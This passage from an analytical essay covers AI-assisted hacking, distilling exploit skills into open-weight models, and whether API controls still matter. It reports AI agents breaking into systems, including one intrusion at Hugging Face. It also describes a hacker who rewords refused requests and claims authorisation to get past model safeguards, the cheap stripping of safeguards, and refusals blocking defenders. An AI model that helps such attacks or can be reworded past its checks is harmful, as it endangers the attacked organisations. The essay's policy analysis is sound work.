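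Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving them from test versions to users faster, and not publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. Firefox and Chrome have both moved to weekly updates, which may still be too slow. The researchers are more worried about phones and routers, which often wait weeks or months for updates. If an attacker needs two days to exploit a flaw after its fix becomes public, a phone that gets the update after 60 days would be exposed for 58.

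Some outsiders already watch for fixes. Cornelißen recalls that in August someone scanned an open-source programmer's proposed security fix within about ten minutes.

### Could a small student do the same?

Cheap distilled models matter most for attacks that need a fixed level of skill, because a student model that reaches that level can be useful to an attacker even if it is far worse than its teacher. It is not yet known whether a small student could turn Firefox fixes into attacks. GLM-5.3 is a very large model, so Epoch AI's result is weak evidence about models that run on a single workstation.

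Earlier distilled models were weaker on hard puzzles and long tasks, and an attempt on Firefox lasted at least half a day. But a program can check whether an attack retrieved the file, so someone could collect GLM-5.3's successful agent records and train a student only on those. Such a project would need an environment like the one Epoch AI spent so much to build.

A student could also succeed less often than GLM-5.3 and still cost less per success. Suppose GLM-5.3 succeeds in half its attempts at $1,000 each, while a small student succeeds in one attempt out of ten at $50 each. The average cost per success would be $2,000 for GLM-5.3 and $500 for the student. These figures are invented, and the comparison only works if the student succeeds at least occasionally.

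### Attacks in autumn 2026

Most known attackers have been using AI for much easier work than breaking into an up-to-date browser. On 24 November the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on computer security, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) attributes the attacks to people using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a language model plan and carry out the steps of an attack. Security professionals originally built these frameworks to test their clients' defences.

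Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes the agency as saying that attackers combine the frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to other companies' models. Open weights are therefore only one source of the attackers' models, and the published accounts don't give the share of attacks that used them. The frameworks also contribute by keeping an agent working through a target's systems for hours without a person directing each step.

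Johnson also reports direct evidence that attackers don't need the newest open-weight models. The security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents, and its employee Eric Loui described attackers using older models such as DeepSeek's. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked for a way in, without saying how to look for one. The agent found and exploited a common type of flaw within 90 minutes. Open-weight models passed the fixed threshold for this attack some time ago, so further delay in matching the closed frontier would not have helped the victim.

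The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses attackers were exploiting, and thinks good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the agency considers the attacks noisy and therefore easy to detect, although later frameworks might be stealthier. Good security practice is sound advice for the attacks the NCSC describes, in which organisations had usually left known problems unfixed. It helps less with the patch gap, where even a careful user has to wait for the update. The agency's account doesn't suggest that attackers used open-weight models the way Epoch AI did.

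It's harder to tell how much total harm has increased. In late September, Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, after the run of vulnerability disclosures that led Lambert to reconsider the risks of open models, experts still hadn't seen a matching rise in exploitation. The NCSC's later report may reflect incidents that took weeks to come to light. Some attackers may also have switched to AI tools without attacking many more organisations.

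Security companies also disagree. Kobie (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, that some firms can't keep up with demand and blame AI for the increase in attacks, while others dispute that account. Together, the reports are good evidence that attackers now use cheap AI routinely, but weaker evidence about how many successful attacks it has added.

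### Open models in defenders' hands

Defenders use open-weight models too, sometimes because the safeguards on closed models block their requests. In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and took some internal datasets and credentials. The company first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions with closed models, through their APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands.

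Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the team ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead. The analysis took hours rather than the usual days, and no stolen credentials or attack data left the company's systems. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it.

Fortune (2026) reports that several OpenAI models carried out the attack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. The closed models that had refused much of Hugging Face's work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. In this incident, closed models did the damage and an open-weight model helped investigate it, which is the reverse of what people usually fear.

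One case doesn't show whether attackers or defenders benefit more. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and the company says its experience isn't an argument against safety measures on closed ones. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast, so a small company or a local hospital might not have the hardware to do the same. But fixed thresholds apply to defenders as well, since GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models and the lag didn't matter for reading a log.

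Epoch AI's study also helped defenders, since GLM-5.3 found a flaw that Mozilla could then fix. Using AI to defend a live network is harder. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues in Martin's report that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A mistake by a defender's agent might shut down the systems it is supposed to protect, while an attacker whose agent makes a mistake can usually try again.

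## Whether API controls still matter once an open model catches up

A closed developer achieves little by blocking a request for hacking help if the person can get equally good help from an open-weight model. In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 was about as good at building exploits as Claude Mythos Preview. Some people think API controls become pointless once an open model catches up like this. How much the controls could have achieved before then depends on who could have stopped the ability from spreading.

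### The cases compared

The costs in the table cover only the final training run, priced at $2 per GPU-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed for R1. A dash means there is no usable estimate.

| Student | Teacher | Kind of task | Cost | Who could have stopped the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 32B student | R1 (intermediate version) | Exam questions | $2,300–3,400 | DeepSeek |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Exam questions | $304 | Nobody, once Alibaba had published the weights |
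| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (closed) | Exam questions | $14 | Google |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | Exam questions | $50,000 | Nobody |
| OpenThinker-Agent-32B | GLM-4.7 | Software tasks | about $2,000 | Nobody |
| CyberForge's best student | GPT-5.4-mini (closed) | Repairing security flaws | – | OpenAI |
| OpenAegis | GLM-5.2 | Reproducing security flaws | – | Nobody |
| Kimi K3 | Claude, according to US accusations | Coding and agent work | – | Anthropic, in part |
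| GLM-5.3 | Another US company's closed model, according to Anthropic | Hacking puzzles | – | That company |

A closed developer could have intervened in four of these nine cases, and two of the four rest on accusations that outsiders can't check. OpenAI accuses people working for Moonshot of copying its models, but Lawfare reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubts that the performance of Moonshot's K3 "can be explained away by distillation".

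Closed developers can enforce their terms of service as well as block accounts. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate's judiciary committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all judged that the copying they had detected breached those terms. DeepSeek and Z.ai gave up any such claim over R1 and GLM-5.3 by releasing them under the MIT licence.

Blocking access to one teacher model rarely stops a group for long. If Google had cut off the s1 team, it could have used R1 instead. The team did switch to R1 a week later for s1.1 and got better results. Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) lists ten key open-weight releases by six companies between January 2025 and August 2026. American developers also use open models as teachers. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nvidia distilled its latest Nemotron models largely from Chinese open-weight models, and the research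 institute Ai2 used a mix of open and closed teachers for its Olmo models.

### The argument that controls become pointless

The case against controlling an ability that is already public goes like this:

1. An open-weight model reaches a certain level of hacking ability.
2. Its developer can't recall the weights, and users can remove its safeguards.
3. Anyone can train other models on its traces and agent records.
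4. Attackers can run the model or one of its students.
5. Closed developers that withhold the same level of ability therefore prevent nothing.

The security newsletter *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) came close to this conclusion in June. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to put less effort into guardrails and more into securing systems. The premises are mostly true, but it goes too far to say that API controls achieve nothing once an open model catches up.

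### When an open model has really caught up

Whether one model has caught up with another depends on the task. For building exploits, the evidence that the open-weight GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview is fairly good. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), a gap that chance alone could easily produce. On another 100 tasks, which required taking control of an open-source program's execution, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both scored zero, so GLM-5.3 had gained a skill that its predecessor lacked.

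Equal coding scores are much weaker evidence, as Kimi K3 showed in July. Rankings can differ even between two closed models. The table gives percentage scores from CAISI's July assessment.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported problems) | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench | 38.1 | 40.7 |
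| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 48.4 | 70.5 |

GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 by 22 points on the hacking puzzles, even though Opus 4.8 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified. Refusals may account for some of the gap, because CAISI disabled the developers' filters but left the models' own refusal training in place. Either way, a developer thinking of loosening its controls should compare models on hacking tests, preferably unpublished ones.

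### Recall, safeguards and free traces

The premise that a released model can't be recalled is the easiest to accept. AISI calls the misuse risk from publishing a model with dangerous abilities "persistent and irreversible". Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, and many attackers wouldn't need to remove them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused during ten exploit-building tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 also attempted every offensive task in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

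Closed models' safeguards fail too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of prompts that got past the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on any subject. Unlike Z.ai, though, xAI and Google can still fix a weakness for every user.

Anyone can train on an open-weight model's text, but the resulting student may not be as capable as its teacher. OpenThinker-Agent-32B and Amazon's puzzle-solving students both fell short of their teachers on difficult tasks, and the environments needed to collect hacking records can cost far more than the training run.

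### What it takes to run the models

A computer has to hold a model's weights in memory to run it at a useful speed. The memory needed is

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often store each parameter in 16 or 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits, or half a byte, saves memory but usually loses some accuracy. At 4 bits, a model with 3 trillion parameters takes 1.5 terabytes, and a 32-billion-parameter student takes 16 gigabytes.

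| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Chips with 80 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.78 trillion | 1,390 gigabytes | 18 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 377 gigabytes | 5 |
| Distilled student | 32 billion | 16 gigabytes | 1 |

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists GLM-5.3 at 320 billion parameters, which would take only 160 gigabytes of memory. That size is hard to reconcile with reports that it shares a base model with the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. All these memory figures are for the weights alone, and a long agent task needs more memory for the text the model is working on.

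Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, but the selection changes from token to token, so all the model's parameters have to be quickly accessible. An ordinary computer could keep them on a disk, but it would then have to read up to 52 gigabytes for every token, which takes about 7.4 seconds on a drive that reads 7 gigabytes a second. At that rate, writing a million tokens would take 86 days.

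Uren wants policymakers to prepare for everyone having a model at the level of Mythos 5 on their desk. K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's newest cyber ranges, but it needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, which few desktop computers have. Uren's scenario requires much smaller models to reach the same level, and the time that takes adds to the lag that AISI measures.

A 32-billion-parameter student already fits on a good gaming graphics card. It struggles with hard and long tasks, so it would be a poor choice for attacking an up-to-date browser or a well-defended network, but this may not matter for simpler attacks. Uren thinks a locally run Qwen 3.6 could now provide the same automation as the closed models a hacker recently used to attack at least 14 companies.

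Renting chips removes most of the hardware problem for larger models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on cloud servers. At $2 per chip-hour, the 18 chips for K3.1 Pro would cost $864 a day. A standard eight-chip machine for GLM-5.3 would cost $768 for 48 hours, the most time Epoch AI allowed for one attack on Firefox. For short jobs, paying a hosting service by the token is cheaper, as AISI did when it tested open-weight models through outside providers. Hardware is therefore a small obstacle for a criminal group with a few thousand dollars, though still a real one for a teenager with a laptop.

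An attacker who rents computing power also relies on a company that could stop them. A service that runs the model for its customers can read and filter their requests, while a company that rents out bare machines may know little more than who is paying. In its October blueprint, OpenAI proposes that governments require services that host AI models to secure the systems they control. Such rules could restore some control over open-weight models, but an attacker could use a host in another country or run the model on hacked machines.

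### What withholding still prevents

For a ban on matched abilities to prevent nothing, every attacker it blocks would have to switch to an open-weight model and do as well there. The number of attacks prevented is

attacks prevented = attempts blocked × share of blocked attackers who don't switch

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts through a closed model, its safeguards block 300, and attackers retry 80% of the blocked attempts on an open-weight model. The safeguards then prevent the other 60. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real share that moves to open-weight models. That share should rise as hosting gets easier and open-weight models improve.

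The security company OALABS obtained the files that the hacker in Uren's example had left on a server, and found more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 flagged nine requests and GPT-5.2 flagged one. Each time, the hacker reworded the request, stressed that the work was authorised and got the help. Saxe expects attackers to avoid closed models, but this one didn't, so at least some attackers still use systems that closed developers control. In this case, though, the controls did almost nothing to stop the attacks.

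Uren explains that a model can't tell an authorised security test from a crime without knowing who is asking. This seriously weakens a filter that checks one request at a time, but a developer can also add up the evidence about an account. Nine flags in several hundred sessions are easy to overlook individually, but together they might justify asking a customer for proof of authorisation. An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately is never asked for that proof, and leaves no record that a developer could use to warn the victims.

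API controls are worth keeping mainly because closed models continue to improve. GPT-6 Astra models solved the AISI range that K3.1 Pro did not solve. On Epoch AI's October index, GLM-5.3 was 11 points behind GPT-6 Astra, or almost five months of progress at the recent average rate. API controls can still limit who uses the abilities that only closed models have.

Anthropic may soon have a wider lead over open models to protect. On 30 November it postponed its newest model by six weeks to develop more safeguards, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if the company isn't satisfied by January. An open model's success at one level of capability is no reason to release a stronger model without safeguards.

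API controls also affect what other developers can copy. If a frontier model starts answering exploit requests that GLM-5.3 could handle, its answers may still be better training data than GLM-5.3's. OpenAI's experiment with hidden reasoning suggested that a strong teacher model passes on skills beyond the tasks it is asked to do. Relaxing refusals for requests that an open model can already handle could therefore help open developers reach the next level of capability.

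### What the different sides want

AISI treats the lag as time to prepare, which runs out for a given level of ability once an open-weight model reaches it. The outcome then depends on how much defenders have already fixed. AISI repeats the NCSC's advice to invest in basic security and AI-assisted defence, and thinks several imperfect safeguards together could still reduce the risk from open weights. It doesn't say whether closed developers should relax their refusals. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* applies similar reasoning to the danger of AI takeover. If closed models are under control, it argues, a lead of about six months would give them time to warn people and plan a response.

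Anthropic and OpenAI defend staged release, in which trusted defenders get strong models before everyone else. The best evidence for it comes from Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues say its members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. That is a large head start, but the count doesn't show how many of the flaws were urgent or how many users have received fixes. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) also points out that researchers can find many of the same bugs without such models.

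After the open model GLM-5.3 caught up, Anthropic accepted that some defenders needed more help but didn't extend the same help to the public. One week after publishing its comparison with GLM-5.3, it announced a wider programme for security professionals in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Approved customers can apply for one of three levels of access, all of which include the company's most capable models with fewer blocks. For everyone else, Anthropic kept safeguards that "block most cyber work".

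OpenAI has also made its strongest hacking tools easier for defenders to use. Axios reports that in June it made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive. In September it promised $1 billion for subsidised access, training and support in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners during the two weeks before it planned to publish the weights, according to Axios. That gave them enough time to test the model, but hardly enough to find and fix flaws across the world's software.

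In April, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert, who has defended open models, called a gap of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models "a total blessing" because it left time to monitor new abilities and still let open models thrive. Lambert counts from when a laboratory first has the ability in private, while AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months counts from release. If the laboratory had kept the model private for three months, AISI's range would become 7 to 10 months by Lambert's measure, near the low end of his range.

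By the end of October, Lambert was less comfortable with having written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked. Lambert now doubted that "fine" described a forced and expensive change in how the whole industry maintains software. Lambert gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability, but still objected to predictions of disaster, partly because an exploit is only part of an attack. For example, the page Epoch AI built to steal files from Firefox users does no harm until someone visits it. Lambert expects people to get through the trouble by patching, which implies shifting effort to patching once an open model catches up.

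In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe goes further and argues for making closed models' hacking abilities widely available under monitoring. The priority is to help defenders adopt AI faster, even if attackers sometimes gain access to closed models as a result. Saxe also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models. Otherwise, Saxe warns, much of the world's infrastructure could end up run by models under China's indirect control, which Saxe considers a much greater risk than the help American open-weight models would give attackers.

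Other defenders of openness care most about who gets to use the tools. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argues advanced defence should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not only to the partners of a few closed companies. Their favourite example is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its July break-in. Ng (2026), in *When guardrails go wrong*, takes it as clear evidence that open models make defence easier.

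Depending on an API has its own risk, because defenders can lose access to it. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that on 12 June, Amazon told the White House about a way around Fable's safeguards. The government then imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos that covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew both products because the rule was too complex to follow. A security team that relied on them lost its tools, which couldn't happen with a model on its own servers. The incident is a good reason for defenders to keep an open-weight model as a backup, though it doesn't show that restricting access is wrong.

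Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks the benefits to defenders are overstated. According to The Next Web, he says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities" because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. This is a strong argument for thinking carefully before publishing weights, but it is less useful to a closed developer deciding what to do after a rival has published its own.

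### Options once a level has been matched

A developer in that position has three main options, which it can combine. Not every person or organisation in the table has addressed this exact situation, so some matches are inferred from their general positions.

| Option | Closest to the view of | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relax refusals and rely on monitoring | Saxe | More defenders can use the best tools | Attackers get a convenient service, and copiers may get a better teacher |
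| Keep refusals for the public and relax them for approved defenders | Anthropic, OpenAI | Controls still slow some attackers | Defenders without approval are blocked |
| Put more effort into patching and basic security | AISI, Lambert, Uren | Protects against open and closed models alike | Slow, expensive and never finished |

It is hard to relax refusals only for tasks that an open-weight model can already do. A filter can detect a request for an exploit, but it can't easily determine whether GLM-5.3 could have built that exploit. A job may also start with work that an open-weight model could do and require much more skill 40 steps later.

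The developer could get around this by having an older model answer such requests. If a closed model and GLM-5.3 are equally good at hacking, the closed model can help a defender without adding much to what attackers can already do, and anyone distilling it would gain little they couldn't get from GLM-5.3. The developer would keep its safeguards on newer models and continue to watch for abuse. Defenders would get weaker help than approved customers do, but they could have it immediately and wouldn't need a rack of expensive chips.

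Keeping every refusal in place is easiest to justify when it is uncertain whether the open model has caught up. A developer might have only a few test results, and it is easier to lift a block next month than to undo an attack. The refusals become harder to justify as the evidence that the model has caught up improves, because they then hinder defenders more than attackers. Approval programmes reduce the burden on defenders but may not help an organisation that has just discovered an intruder and hasn't yet applied.

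The case for patching is the least disputed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, which disagree about open weights, all signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter calling for a worldwide surge in defensive work. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* describes one approach, in which AI agents continuously find, check and fix flaws in a company's own code. OpenAI says defenders have two advantages over attackers who use open-weight models: direct access to their own code and the use of frontier models. Defenders lose the second advantage if attackers can freely use the same frontier models, so continuous patching still needs API controls on the capabilities that open models don't yet have.
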